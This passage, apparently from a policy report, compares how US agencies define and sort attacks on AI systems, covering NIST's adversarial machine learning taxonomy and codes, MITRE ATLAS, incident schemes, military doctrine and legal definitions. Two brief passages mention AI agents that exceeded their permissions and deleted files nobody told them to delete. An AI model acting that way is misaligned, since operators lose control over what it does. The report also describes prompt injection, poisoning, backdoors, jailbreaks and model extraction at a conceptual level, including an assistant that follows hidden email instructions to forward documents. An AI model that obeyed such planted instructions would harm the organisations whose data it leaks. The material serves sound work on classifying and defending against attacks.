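The same researchers noticed a less obvious conflict over "threat model". In research on attacks against machine learning, a threat model is an assumption stated at the start, often in mathematical form, such as that the attacker can change each pixel of an image only slightly. Network defenders use the phrase for findings about what real attackers can do or have done. Spring and colleagues point out that someone who can alter a file can usually alter it as much as they like, so an assumption that limits the attacker to small changes may not describe any real attacker. If NIST and CISA agreed to exchange threat models, one might send a mathematical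 assumption and the other a report on a hostile group.

The two meanings of "AI security" that Gekker and colleagues identified are easier to confuse when one office works on both, as NIST's AI centre does. If the centre announced that it would spend more on AI security, a reader could not tell which of the two would get the money.

### Two words for one idea

Different terms sometimes mean nearly the same thing. The definition of AML from NIST's NCCoE includes "extracting information about the behavior and characteristics" of a machine-learning system and learning how to manipulate its inputs. Congress defines counter-AI in almost identical phrases and may have started from NIST's wording.

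The definitions still differ in marginal cases, because Congress requires an intention to subvert a system, while NCCoE requires only a "preferred outcome". A company that alters images to test its own cameras could be doing AML in NCCoE's sense without doing counter-AI in Congress's. Both definitions also refer to learning how to manipulate a system but not to the manipulation itself, probably by accident. A sensible reader would reach the same answer about the painted containers at the port under either definition.

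The terms for how much access an attacker has match more completely. Bastian uses "white box" for an attacker who can see inside a model and "black box" for one who can only send inputs and look at the outputs. Spring and colleagues call these "full-access" and "query-access", because they find the names more descriptive and less divisive. A crosswalk can pair these terms in two rows, but it would need a note on Bastian's additional term, "hidden box", for an attacker who has no direct access and has to guess how the model works.

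The change from "AI" to "SI" has created many more pairs like these. NSA's web page now defines "SI Security", but the definition still covers training data, models and their development. The main practical risk is that someone who searches for only one abbreviation will miss half the records.

### One idea with different limits

Two bodies can agree on the core meaning of a term but disagree about its scope. In the A2IWG's charter, adversarial AI is broader than AML, which follows from the usual view that machine learning is one branch of AI. A program that follows hand-written rules can count as AI without having learned from data, so an attack on it would presumably be adversarial AI but not AML.

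The definitions also differ on whether the terms include defence. NCCoE's 2020 page described AML as something malicious actors do and called the defensive side "ML security". Spring and colleagues include both attack and defence in AML. Bastian's briefing uses "adversarial AI" in both senses. Its opening slide mentions only ways to attack AI systems, but a later one adds "the evaluation steps and defenses needed to safeguard performance". Because the later slide refers to "our AI systems", it would exclude an American attempt to fool another country's AI, which the opening slide would include.

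Definitions of "AI security" differ on whether it covers accidents. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) assigns intentional attacks to security and unintentional failures to safety, while Gekker and colleagues want AI security standards to protect systems from both. "Safety" is also used more broadly. According to *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, the *International AI Safety Report* includes malicious use under safety. In the earlier example, two reports described agents that exceeded their permissions with no attacker involved. Those reports would come within security standards under Gekker and colleagues' wording, but an office that separates safety from security would pass them to its safety staff.

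AI can expose previously unnoticed limits in older cybersecurity terms. CISA's glossary defines an attack surface as the ways in which an adversary "can enter a system and potentially cause damage". NSA warns that AI opens "a large and volatile attack surface". At the port, the attacker painted some containers without entering the system in the ordinary sense. An inspector applying CISA's definition strictly could list every network connection at the terminal but leave out the view from the gate camera.

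NIST had a similar mismatch within its own publications. Spring and colleagues criticised the 2019 draft taxonomy for not reconciling its terms with those in NIST's existing computer security glossary. They also thought it was too close to academic research and included little on failures that arise after an organisation puts a model to use. They expected the next draft to improve. Their criticism suggests that anyone collecting definitions should check each agency's documents against one another before comparing agencies.

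### One idea at different levels of detail

Agencies can also agree on what they are describing but divide it into broader or narrower categories. Bastian sorts attacks into evasion, poisoning and model inversion, and uses "model inversion" for both reconstructing a model and discovering facts about its training data. Researchers at Microsoft and Harvard listed 11 ways someone can deliberately make a machine-learning system fail, and Spring and colleagues reproduce the list. It has separate entries for model stealing, membership inference (working out whether a particular record was in the training data) and model inversion.

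Suppose one office uses Bastian's scheme and records nine cases of model inversion. Another uses the longer list and records four cases of inversion, three of membership inference and two of model stealing. Adding up the second office's figures shows that both recorded nine attacks, but dividing the first office's nine into the finer classes would require going back to the case files. Agencies that are unsure how much detail they will need therefore have a reason to record more, as long as staff can tell the finer classes apart.

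The method fails if a fine class does not fit inside a single coarse one. The Microsoft and Harvard list includes attacks on the supply chain, meaning the outside sources of data, software and ready-made models. An attacker might use a supplier to plant poisoned data or to steal a model, so these cases would not all fall under one of Bastian's headings. Both the list and the briefing use the name "model inversion", but the list uses it for only part of what Bastian means. If an analyst matched the two schemes by name alone, the first office would appear to have nine cases and the second only four.

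### Which conflicts matter

A search like this will turn up more conflicts than agencies have time to settle. They can prioritize by asking whether a conflict changes who must act, what they must report, or what they count. If it changes none of these, the agencies can record both wordings in a crosswalk without settling on one.

"White box" and "full access" pass this test because no duty or total depends on which one an analyst writes. "Adversarial AI" fails it because, in the earlier example, adding hostile use to the definition raised the monthly count from five to eight. The dispute about whether AI security covers accidents may also affect whether the security staff or the engineers who built an agent have to investigate its behaviour.

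Whether an agency must fix a software flaw can depend on which definition of "vulnerability" is used. MITRE leads a programme that gives known vulnerabilities a number, called a CVE-ID, and NIST's National Vulnerability Database accepts only flaws that have one. When government rules require civilian agencies to patch all "known" vulnerabilities, officials usually take this to mean those in the database, according to Spring and colleagues. By 2020 a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon had published a warning that attackers could fool a common type of machine-learning classifier. The centre called this a vulnerability, but the flaw had no CVE-ID, so on the usual reading agencies had no duty to act on it.

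The programme has no strict definition of "vulnerability". It leaves most decisions to about 120 organisations that can assign the numbers, partly so that different industries and legal systems can keep their own definitions. By August 2020 it had about 140,000 entries. People could disagree about the concept and still know which flaws were on the list, because they accepted one decision for each case. Agencies that cannot agree on a definition of "adversarial AI" might similarly let one office decide which incidents go into a joint count.

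The result of the test can also depend on what the agencies are doing. Bastian's two versions of adversarial AI, with and without defences, would produce the same incident log, since nobody reports a defence as an incident, but very different totals in a survey of research spending. An agency that spends $10 million on studying attacks and $40 million on defences could truthfully report either $10 million or $50 million for "adversarial AI". Agencies could share incident reports without settling that conflict, but they would have to settle it before comparing their budgets.

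## Choosing a scheme for sorting attacks

Agencies that agree on what "poisoning" and "prompt injection" mean still have to decide how to sort the attacks they record. The main US scheme is NIST's taxonomy, which uses five criteria together. The alternatives mostly rely on one: the technique, the steps the attacker took, or what happened to the victim.

### How NIST classifies an attack

The analyst starts with the type of system. Vassilev and colleagues separate predictive AI, which picks a label or estimates a number, from generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. The camera tool at the port is predictive, and a chatbot is generative. The two categories sometimes overlap, because people also use generative models for predictive tasks, such as judging whether a customer's message is friendly or hostile.

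The next criterion is the stage of the system's life at which the attack happens, training or deployment. A backdoor attack spans both, since the attacker plants the trigger during training and uses it during deployment. The boundary is harder to place when a system keeps learning after release. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from the people it talked to on Twitter. Users poisoned it in less than 24 hours, and Microsoft took it down. An analyst who takes "training" to mean "before release" would wrongly class this as a deployment attack.

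With generative AI, the stage can also show who could have prevented the attack, because often one company trains a general model, another adapts it, and a third builds an application on top of it.

In this taxonomy, the attacker's goal is the property of the system that the attacker tries to break. A foreign spy and a prankster who fool the same camera have the same goal, even if their motives differ. An availability attack stops other people from using the system reliably and without delay, for example by sending inputs that take the model unusually long to process. An integrity attack makes the system perform wrongly in a way that suits the attacker. A privacy attack extracts restricted information about the training data or the model.

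Attackers of generative AI can have a fourth goal, misuse, which means bypassing an owner's restrictions on a system's output. The usual example is a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a chatbot to answer a request it should refuse. Here the attacker is a user of the system, and the victim may be someone who has never used it.

Capabilities are what the attacker can control. Vassilev and colleagues list six for predictive systems. Five are control of the training data, the model's parameters, the source code and the inputs at deployment, and the ability to send queries. The sixth, "label limit", is a restriction, because it describes an attacker who can add training examples but can't choose their labels. The list for generative systems is shorter and adds "resource control", the ability to change a document or web page that the model will read. Someone who hides instructions in an email has this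 capability even without access to the AI assistant that reads it.

Finally, the analyst considers how much the attacker knew. NIST places a "gray-box" attacker, who might know a model's design but not its parameters, between the white-box and black-box attackers of the previous section. Vassilev and colleagues consider black-box attacks the most practical, and say that researchers study white-box attacks mainly to test systems against the worst case.

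Most of the answers are easy for the painted containers at the port. The system was predictive and already deployed, and someone who controlled its inputs attacked its integrity. But the terminal's staff probably wouldn't know what the attacker knew about the model. Investigators often have this difficulty with the scheme because they have to work backwards from the damage, whereas researchers who design an attack can fill in all five answers in advance.

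### The numbered index

The 2025 edition also gives attacks codes, such as NISTAML.015 for indirect prompt injection, in which the malicious instructions come from content the model processes rather than from its user. The index groups the codes under five headings.

| Heading | Example for predictive AI | Example for generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Availability (01) | Energy-latency attack (014) | Indirect prompt injection (015) |
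| Integrity (02) | Evasion (022) | Misaligned outputs (027) |
| Privacy (03) | Membership inference (033) | Compromising connected resources (039) |
| Misuse (04) | None | Prompt injection (018) |
| Supply chain (05) | Model poisoning (051) | Model poisoning (051) |

Four of the headings are goals, but "supply chain" is a route of attack. Partly because of this mixture, model poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the model directly, has three codes: 011 when it harms availability, 026 when it harms integrity, and 051 when it comes from a supplier. If a supplier tampers with a model so that it misreads certain images, both 026 and 051 seem to apply. An official who searches an incident log for 011 alone will miss cases logged under the other two codes.

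Prompt injection has the opposite problem. Code 018 appears under all four goals and 015 under three, so an analyst cannot tell the attacker's goal from either code. An agency that counted every code beginning with "01" as an attack on availability would include indirect prompt injections that leaked documents and left the system running normally. The index has 36 entries for attacks but only 23 different codes.

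Evasion is also hard to code because it has a general code, 022, and a separate one for black-box evasion, 025. Which one fits the painted containers depends on what the attacker knew, so two careful analysts with the same evidence could choose differently.

Some of the inconsistencies look like drafting errors. Codes 016 and 017, for indirect prompt injections that disrupt a system, are in the document's body but not its index. The index lists 018 as "Prompt Injection", while the body uses the code for all "direct prompting attacks" and treats direct prompt injection as a subset. The body also discusses extracting a generative model by querying it, but the index lists model extraction only under predictive AI. This omission is awkward now that NSA, the FBI and CISA are warning about the copying of American language models. On 3 June 2025 NIST announced on its web page for the 2025 edition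 that a later revision would address an error on the first page of the index.

This matters little to a reader who wants to look up an attack. NIST added the index partly for "navigation", according to its announcement of the 2025 edition, and listing an attack in several places makes it easier to find. But multiple listings cause problems when agencies use the same codes to count attacks.

### How the taxonomy has changed

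| Edition | Published | Main additions | Main replacements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft IR 8269 | October 2019 | A first set of terms and classes, mostly for classifiers | None |
| AI 100-2 E2023 | January 2024 | A fuller account of predictive AI and a preliminary one of generative AI | The 2019 draft as a whole |
| AI 100-2 E2025 | March 2025 | The numbered index, supply-chain attacks and much more on generative AI | "Abuse" became "misuse" |
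| Draft SP 2400-102 | 9 November 2026 | A separate index of attacks on AI agents | "AI systems" became "SI systems" |

*A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tabassi, Burns and colleagues, 2019) was a draft by one author at NIST and four at MITRE. NIST asked for comments by 16 December 2019, then extended the deadline to the end of January 2020. NCCoE was still reviewing the comments in December 2020. NIST never issued a final version. In March 2023 it declared the draft obsolete and published a new one by Oprea and Vassilev, which was open for comment until 30 September.

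The final version of that draft appeared in January 2024, more than four years after the first attempt. Two of its authors, Hyrum Anderson and Alie Fordyce, later wrote in a post for Cisco that the 2024 edition dealt mainly with predictive AI and that its coverage of attacks on generative AI was preliminary. For the 2025 edition, they and their co-authors expanded the generative part, with more on prompt injection and data extraction. They also added attacks through suppliers, but left these out of the diagrams because they do not violate a property of any particular model.

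The fourth goal was called "abuse" in the older edition and was renamed in the newer one, although "abuse" still appears in the newer edition's list of keywords. An agency with older records would need a crosswalk entry matching the old name to the new one.

The 2025 edition of NIST's taxonomy gives AI agents only two paragraphs and describes security research on them as "still in its early stages" (Vassilev et al., 2025). In January 2026, NIST published a notice asking the public for information on securing AI agents (Federal Register, 2026). The notice cited the 2025 edition as a taxonomy of adversarial machine learning "generally".

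The November 2026 draft focuses on attacks on agents. According to NIST (2026), the new agent index sits alongside the general one, and both allow "fine-grain referencing". The draft keeps the same overall arrangement of system types, stages, goals, capabilities and knowledge (Hamin et al., 2026). NIST is accepting comments until 18 December 2026, so agencies that want different categories can still ask for them.

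The gaps between editions have shrunk from years to months. The faster pace suits a field in which agents went from two paragraphs to the main subject in 20 months. It also means that an agency should record the edition with every code.

### What the critics wanted

NIST's taxonomy has drawn criticism from people who do security work for the government. In *Comments on NIST IR 8269*, three researchers at the Software Engineering Institute explained why they found the 2019 draft too academic.

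The main example was a program that counts the people in a video. One organisation uses it at a secure door, where each person has to show a badge and enter a PIN. A pharmacy chain uses it to count customers in a queue and plan its staffing. If the program fails to detect people in winter hats, an intruder in a hat can follow an employee through the secure door, which breaks the organisation's security policy. The same failure makes the pharmacy's count wrong but doesn't break its security policy, which protects customers' identities and doesn't cover accuracy.

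The researchers wrote that even a hat designed to fool the program causes a security violation only at the door. In the pharmacy it remains a problem of robustness, meaning how well the program copes with unusual inputs. Under NIST's criteria, the designed hat counts as evasion in both places, because the label describes what the attacker did to the model, not whether anyone's security suffered.

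SEI also pointed to parts of a working system that the draft had overlooked. Operators keep benchmark data to check that a deployed model still performs well. An attacker could alter this data to make a good model appear to be failing, so that the operator wastes money on retraining it. An attacker could also make a failing model appear to perform well, which might lead intelligence analysts to trust bad results. The draft had a label only for the first attack.

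A third complaint was that many definitions assumed a classifier. The draft described poisoning as an attempt to increase the number of misclassified samples, which excluded attacks on a system that groups intelligence reports without labels. The draft also clashed with NIST's own cybersecurity terms over the word "attack". It used the word for a method, but network defenders also use it for an actual assault on a system. SEI asked NIST to map one vocabulary onto the other.

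NIST replaced the draft instead of revising it, so the best evidence of a response is in the later editions. Vassilev and colleagues now define data poisoning as inserting or modifying training samples, and say it applies to every method of learning. That answers the complaint about classifiers, at least for poisoning. The section on suppliers also covers more of the working system, but the 2025 index still has no entry for tampering with benchmark data. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge "notable differences in terminology" between communities and explain some of them, but they don't provide the full mapping that SEI requested. They also still present their terms as consistent with the research literature.

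One argument for staying close to research is that academics often demonstrate an attack before criminals use it. A taxonomy built only on real incidents would leave out such an attack until it had harmed someone. Vassilev and colleagues found only a few documented real-world poisoning attacks, against early chatbots, spam filters and malware detection services, so a scheme based on those cases would be very short.

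Luke Richards and eight colleagues at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, part of the Department of Energy, urged NIST to widen its scope to the whole field of secure AI, according to the laboratory's *Guiding Artificial Intelligence Terminology Standards* (2023). Richards argued that researchers and their funders turn to NIST for precise definitions, and that shared definitions could support testing frameworks.

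NIST has kept the narrower scope. The drawback is clearest when someone steals a model. A thief who reconstructs it by sending queries has carried out model extraction (code 031), while one who breaks into the server and copies the file has committed an ordinary cyber attack, which Vassilev and colleagues leave to other taxonomies. The owner has lost the same model in both cases. But a taxonomy of all AI security would have to include most of ordinary cybersecurity, for which agencies already have schemes. Vassilev and colleagues describe relating the two fields as future work.

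Practitioners still seem to be waiting for that. In slides for a workshop in January 2026, ten months after the 2025 edition came out, NIST (2026) listed "no consistent taxonomy" among the gaps that cybersecurity staff had reported to it.

### Sorting by technique, by steps or by incident

The simplest alternative is to ignore goals and sort by technique, as in the list of 11 deliberate failures by researchers at Microsoft and Harvard. Model poisoning then gets one heading instead of three codes. Defences usually work against a technique, so engineers can look up the technique and start work without knowing the attacker's goal. In their post for Cisco, for example, Anderson and Fordyce pair indirect prompt injection with measures such as filtering the model's input, and supply-chain attacks with scanning for vulnerabilities and checking data sets.

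But the number of techniques grows quickly. Vassilev and colleagues describe about ten families of direct prompting attack alone, and someone has to decide whether each new technique needs its own heading. It is also hard to sort only by technique. NIST's web page for the 2025 edition divides attacks on generative AI into evasion and poisoning, which are techniques, and privacy and misuse, which are goals. The edition itself divides them into poisoning, direct prompting and indirect prompt injection.

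MITRE's ATLAS, a public catalogue of methods for attacking AI systems, sorts attacks by the attacker's steps. It is modelled on MITRE's ATT&CK. Its main headings, called tactics, are the attacker's goals at each step, such as reconnaissance, initial access or exfiltration (getting data out), and each tactic has a list of techniques under it. An analyst describes an attack as a sequence of these steps, which can include conventional hacking. This partly addresses SEI's complaint, since real attackers often combine conventional hacking with attacks on AI.

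ATLAS also contains case studies, including one that Vassilev and colleagues cite about VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malicious software. Someone submitted many similar but not identical samples of one ransomware family through a popular virus-sharing platform, which led the service to misclassify that family. In NIST's scheme, this is data poisoning. The sequence of steps is more useful to a defender than that label, because each step was a chance to notice or block the attack.

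A step-by-step scheme can be hard to apply because investigators often see only some of the steps in an attack. They may find the damage but never learn how the attacker prepared. The scheme also makes totals hard to calculate, since one attack can use a dozen techniques and the same technique can serve more than one tactic.

An incident scheme classifies events by what happened, which system was affected, who or what caused it, and how much harm followed. The three-agency log described earlier used a very small incident scheme, with two questions. Incident schemes can include accidents and events of unknown cause, which the other three schemes cannot. They also fit SEI's hat example, because the record can state whether the event broke that organisation's policy.

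Sorting attacks by effect is the natural choice for managers and for anyone who has to report totals to Congress, but it gives engineers much less information. A record of "wrong output, moderate harm" could result from evasion, poisoning or a dirty lens.

### One email under all four schemes

Suppose an agency's AI assistant reads an incoming email that contains hidden instructions and follows them, forwarding agency documents to an outsider.

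| Scheme | Label | What the label leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| NIST taxonomy | Generative AI, deployment, privacy, resource control; codes 015 and 039 | Who did it, how sensitive the documents were, the order of events |
| By technique | Indirect prompt injection | Whether any documents left the agency |
| MITRE ATLAS | Indirect prompt injection, followed by exfiltration through the assistant's email tool | How much harm resulted, and whether the agency has to report it |
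| By incident | Unauthorised disclosure of documents, caused by an adversary | How the attack worked, and so how to prevent the next one |

Vassilev and colleagues use almost the same case to illustrate code 039, "compromising connected resources". The email also needs code 015, because 039 describes what the attacker reached and 015 describes how. An agency that adds up codes would therefore count this one email twice. The case is also partly an integrity attack, since the assistant did something its operator never wanted, and Vassilev and colleagues describe some similar attacks as a blend of the two goals. If the assistant counts as an agent, analysts could also look in the 2026 draft's new index. Agencies would have to test whether their analysts all choose the same codes.

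Analysts could also disagree about how to label the incident. The three-agency log records whether an AI system was the target. One analyst might answer yes because the hidden text manipulated the assistant, while another might answer no because the attacker wanted the documents and used the assistant only to get them. The agencies could avoid this disagreement by recording the manipulated system separately from the information the attacker obtained.

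The schemes differ in how they treat a failed attack. If the agency's mail server had blocked the assistant's attempt to forward the documents, the technique would still be indirect prompt injection. The goal in NIST's taxonomy would still be privacy, since the taxonomy classifies what the attacker sought. In ATLAS, the path would now end with a failed attempt at exfiltration, which would show the defender that the mail server's block worked. The incident record would change most, because no disclosure took place and officials might argue about whether a blocked attempt is an incident at all.

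If instead the documents did leave, but only because an employee typed the wrong address, the incident record would still show an unauthorised disclosure, with a different cause, while the other three schemes would have nothing to record.

### Using more than one scheme

Agencies could use different schemes for different purposes by keeping one record for each event and adding labels from the other schemes as investigators learn more. On the first day, staff at the agency with the compromised assistant might know only that documents had gone to a stranger, which is enough for an incident record. Once somebody finds the hidden text, an analyst can add the NIST codes, and a network defender who traces the whole attack can add the ATLAS path.

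This order suits the evidence, which usually shows the harm first and the method later, if at all. It would also avoid double counting, because the agencies would count records rather than codes, so an email with several codes would still be one event.

Assigning the extra labels takes time, and a small agency may have nobody who can do it. For joint work, the NIST codes seem the most useful addition. They cover attacks on both predictive and generative AI, and no agency has to adopt a rival's vocabulary, since NIST has no operational role. The agencies would need a few local rules for using the codes, though. Each record should have a separate field for the attacker's goal, so that nobody has to guess it from the digits. The agencies would also need to agree on a default code for evasion when they don't know what the attacker knew, and 022 is the obvious choice. To find model poisoning,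 they would have to search for 011, 026 and 051 together.

ATLAS is worth the effort for the smaller number of cases that defenders want to study in detail, such as the blocked email. That email might never appear in a published total, but other agencies using the same assistant would want to know which step failed.

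## Why agencies find it hard to agree on a definition

Some differences in the table of definitions are accidents of drafting that the agencies could fix in a short meeting. Others persist because an agency has a reason to keep its own wording or cannot easily change it. Evidence about AI itself shows that agencies' missions differ and that the subject keeps changing. The evidence on military vocabulary, legal effects and secrecy comes from general cybersecurity, so applying it to AI requires some inference.

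### Using attacks as well as stopping them

The armed forces have uses for attacks on AI, including testing. A red team attacks its own side's systems, with permission, to find their weaknesses, so it needs a supply of working attacks. DARPA (2025), the Defense Department's advanced research agency, told prospective contractors that forces were using AI-enabled battlefield systems "without knowing the risks" and that operational red-teaming of AI did not exist.

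Adversarial AI could also be used against an enemy. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Cyberspace Operations* (2018), the main military doctrine on the subject, provides for offensive missions in foreign networks that may affect weapon systems and command processes. If an enemy's weapon relies on AI, such a mission could presumably include an attack on that AI. This is an inference from general doctrine, whereas DARPA's slides are specifically about AI.

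CISA, Homeland Security's cyber agency, has a more defensive job. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024), which apply to the laws governing CISA, limit a "cybersecurity purpose" to protecting information systems and the information on them. Under the same definitions, a "defensive measure" cannot destroy or substantially harm another owner's system without consent.

A single definition does not easily suit both kinds of agency. If the agencies defined adversarial AI as "malicious attacks on AI systems", the military would need another term for its own test attacks. Dropping "malicious" would bring those tests under the definition. If a red team then ran 200 test attacks in a month and outsiders ran three attacks, a shared log would list all 203 under the same term.

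Agencies can also seem to disagree about terms when they actually disagree about whether to disclose a weakness. The Joint Chiefs warn that using a capability that relies on a technical vulnerability may reveal how the capability works and spoil it for later missions. If the same weakness affected an enemy's drones and the cameras at American ports, CISA would want to warn every port, while a unit planning to exploit the weakness would want to keep it secret. The two might argue over whether to call it a "vulnerability", but agreeing on a definition would not settle whether to disclose it.

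Military doctrine offers a good remedy for the vocabulary itself. The Joint Chiefs classify missions only by the intent of whoever orders them, and actions only by their effects, so the same action can belong to an offensive or a defensive mission. Agencies could likewise use "evasion" for a technique, whoever carries it out, and record separately who did it and whether the system's owner had agreed. This would also clarify phrases such as "offensive capabilities", which a former CIA official used in a Cipher Brief article to mean red teams that test an organisation's own AI. Many readers would expect the phrase to mean attacks on someone else's AI.

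### "Attack" and "exploitation" in military doctrine

The word "attack" already has a technical meaning in the armed forces. The Joint Chiefs of Staff define a cyberspace attack as an action in cyberspace that creates "noticeable denial effects" by degrading, disrupting or destroying something. Manipulation also counts if it leads to denial in the physical world. Users will eventually notice an attack because they lose some function.

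Cyberspace exploitation covers gathering intelligence, gaining access to networks and preparing for later operations. It includes every action in an adversary's or third party's networks that does not have the effects of an attack, and it often has to stay hidden to work.

In machine learning, copying a model and extracting its training data are both called attacks, even though neither has to stop anyone from doing what they could do before. If a military unit queried a foreign model until it could build a copy, the original would keep working as usual. Under military doctrine, that looks like exploitation rather than an attack.

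The definitions of attack and exploitation do not mention AI, so classifying other techniques takes some judgement.

| Event | Probable class in doctrine | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Someone copies a model by querying it | Exploitation | The model still works, unless the queries slow it down |
| Someone extracts training data | Exploitation | The act collects information |
| Someone plants a backdoor but has not yet used it | Exploitation | The act prepares for a later operation |
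| The backdoor's trigger makes the model fail | Attack | Users lose a function |
| Hidden instructions make an assistant forward documents | Exploitation | The act collects information |
| Hidden instructions make an assistant delete documents | Attack | Users lose the documents |
| A painted pattern makes a camera misread a truck | Unclear | The painting takes place outside cyberspace |

Prompt injection appears under both headings because doctrine classifies it by its effect, while the machine-learning term describes the method. A table that treated "attack" as meaning the same thing in both vocabularies would therefore be wrong for about half of these examples.

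Military staff treat an operation differently depending on whether it is labelled attack or exploitation. An attack is a form of "fires", the military term for using weapons or other means to create effects on a target. Commanders must coordinate it with physical strikes and comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement. Exploitation in foreign networks also needs a mission order, but it is not fires. An officer who hears that a foreign company has "attacked" American models might think the models were damaged, when the company has copied them and left them running.

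The Joint Chiefs use "malicious cyberspace activity" as a general term because an adversary's intentions may be uncertain. They add a word such as "attack" or "exploitation" only when the context requires it. The agencies could similarly use "malicious activity against AI systems" in joint documents, and then name the technique and its effect. This phrase assumes an adversary, though, so it would not suit an event whose cause nobody knows yet.

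NIST could keep "attack" in its taxonomy, and a crosswalk could explain that the word may correspond to either term in doctrine, depending on the effect. General James Cartwright, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, did something similar for military vocabulary in *Cyberspace Operations Lexicon*, which lists existing definitions beside their equivalents in conventional warfare and the terms they would replace. Cartwright wanted to change the older vocabulary, but the same layout would work for agencies that want to keep theirs.

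The Defense Department itself uses two vocabularies. Its doctrine separates "cyberspace security", which prevents breaches, from "cyberspace defense", which deals with specific threats, while its policy documents use "cybersecurity" for both. The Joint Chiefs explain the difference in a note and use whichever term suits the context.

### Definitions with legal effects

A legal definition can determine who has to report an event, whose rules apply and who receives money. Federal law has at least three definitions of an incident.

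The broadest definition of "incident" is the one that NIST, NSA and CISA cite. It comes from the part of the U.S. Code on federal agencies' information security, and it includes violations of law, security policy or acceptable-use policy. The definition for CISA leaves out those violations and covers only occurrences that actually or imminently jeopardise information or a system without lawful authority. Congress narrowed the term again for incident reporting by critical infrastructure, where a "cyber incident" does not include an occurrence that is only about to cause harm.

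None of the three definitions requires an adversary. The separate term "cybersecurity threat" means an action on or through an information system that may result in an unauthorised effort to harm its security. It excludes actions protected by the First Amendment and those that violate only a consumer term of service or licensing agreement.

Here is how the wording might apply to four events, although an agency's lawyers could disagree with some of the answers.

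| Event | "Incident" for federal agencies | "Incident" for CISA | "Cyber incident" in the reporting law | "Cybersecurity threat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An employee uses a chatbot that office policy forbids, with no data at risk | Yes | No | No | Probably not |
| Staff find hidden instructions in an email just before an AI assistant would have obeyed them | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| An AI agent deletes files that nobody told it to delete | Probably | Probably | Probably | Unclear |
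| A customer copies a model by querying it and breaks only the consumer terms of service | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | No |

The last row could matter for the distillation campaigns that NSA, the FBI and CISA warned about in September 2026. Some of that copying might not count as a "cybersecurity threat", even though NIST's taxonomy treats model extraction as an attack. But the exclusion is narrow, and it might not apply to a company that used stolen passwords or broke a business contract.

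Reporting duties depend on how these terms are defined. On 10 November, Mascellino (2026) reported in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* that only federal civilian agencies had to report incidents to CISA. A rule under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) will extend the duty to many private companies, but the rule had been awaiting White House approval since 1 October. Those companies will have 72 hours to report a qualifying incident once they reasonably believe it has happened.

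Congress left CISA to define which incidents qualify. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024 and missed the October 2025 deadline for finishing it. Many commenters wanted a narrower scope and a closer match with other federal rules. The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). If an interagency group now proposed a broad definition of "AI incident", it could reopen the argument over scope that officials have spent years trying to settle.

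Definitions also affect which agency has authority. Homeland Security administers security policy for most civilian government systems but not for national security systems. Under the U.S. Code, national security systems include those "critical to the direct fulfillment of military or intelligence missions," a category that excludes routine business applications such as logistics. The military unit at the port uses the AI tool to check its cargo, which one lawyer might consider critical to a mission and another might call routine logistics.

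Funding can also depend on a definition. When the Secretary of Homeland Security declares a "significant incident", the declaration can release money from a special fund. Congress authorised $20 million a year for the fund until September 2028, according to the U.S. Code. Officials dealing with a large poisoning campaign would have a practical reason to care whether it counted as a significant incident.

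A 2015 law gives companies legal protection when they share certain information about cyber threats. That protection was due to end on 11 December 2026 unless Congress extended it, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*. Banks, utilities and other industries wanted it to last until 2035. Even while the protection is in force, a company that finds a poisoned data set may ask its lawyers whether the discovery counts as threat information before telling anyone.

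The best remedy is to state that a joint glossary has no legal effect. Congress did something similar in December 2022, when it gathered scattered cybersecurity definitions into one section for CISA and specified that the changes did not alter any agency's authorities or responsibilities. The reporting law still cites an old section for the definition of "incident", although that section no longer contains one. Congress had provided for such outdated citations by making references to the old definitions count as references to the new ones. A joint glossary would need a similar provision for documents that cite an earlier edition.

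Agencies can limit shared records to the facts on which the legal tests depend, such as whether harm had occurred or was only imminent. Each agency's lawyers would then apply their own law to those facts. Musser and colleagues recommended in 2023 that agencies with authority over cybersecurity explain how AI security fits into their existing rules. They saw no need at that time to amend the anti-hacking laws. Such explanations would be quicker to write than new legislation, but they could not fill a gap in the law.

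### Cases that agencies cannot share

Discussing a real case is often the quickest way to find out that two people use a term differently, but some cases are secret, and sometimes the definitions are restricted too. The 2013 edition of the Joint Chiefs' doctrine on cyberspace operations was classified. The 2018 edition was public, apart from a classified appendix. According to DefenseScoop's *New DOD doctrine officially outlines and defines ‘expeditionary cyberspace operations’* (2023), the December 2022 revision is unclassified, but only people with Defense Department access cards can read it.

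The comparison of "attack" and "exploitation" above therefore uses the 2018 wording, which the revision may have changed. DefenseScoop saw a copy of the revision and reported that it includes a new term, "expeditionary cyberspace operations", for operations that require cyber forces to deploy in the physical world. The term might affect how the military classifies someone who gets close to a camera to fool it, but a civilian official without an access card cannot read the revision to check.

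Agencies have good reasons to keep cases from one another. A military unit may not want to reveal a technique it could use again. Agencies that run national security systems must share incident information with the government's civilian incident centre, but only as far as the special rules for those systems allow. CISA also holds confidential material, because the law can protect companies' voluntary reports from disclosure, as Mascellino notes. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether secrecy has already prevented agreement on an AI term, since the evidence would probably be secret too.

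One workable arrangement is to publish the definitions and keep some of the examples classified. The 2018 doctrine did this, and Congress requires something similar for reports on significant incidents, which must be unclassified but may have a classified annex. Each agency's cleared staff could check the classified examples against the published definitions.

People without clearance to see the real cases could use invented ones that keep the disputed feature. For example, an operation that fooled a foreign military's image classifier could be rewritten as a story about a camera at a port. The person who disguises the case might remove the detail that caused the disagreement, so at least one cleared official from each side should compare the two versions.

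### A subject that keeps changing

Definitions of adversarial AI can become outdated as attacks change. Bastian's 2022 briefing for CSIAC, a Defense Department information centre, described adversarial AI as "algorithmic and mathematical approaches" to degrading or deceiving AI systems. That suited attacks on image classifiers, where an attacker could calculate which pixels to change. But a prompt injection can be a single sentence in ordinary English. Read strictly, the definition excludes prompt injection, which The Cipher Brief described three years later as widely recognised to be the top risk for applications built on language models.

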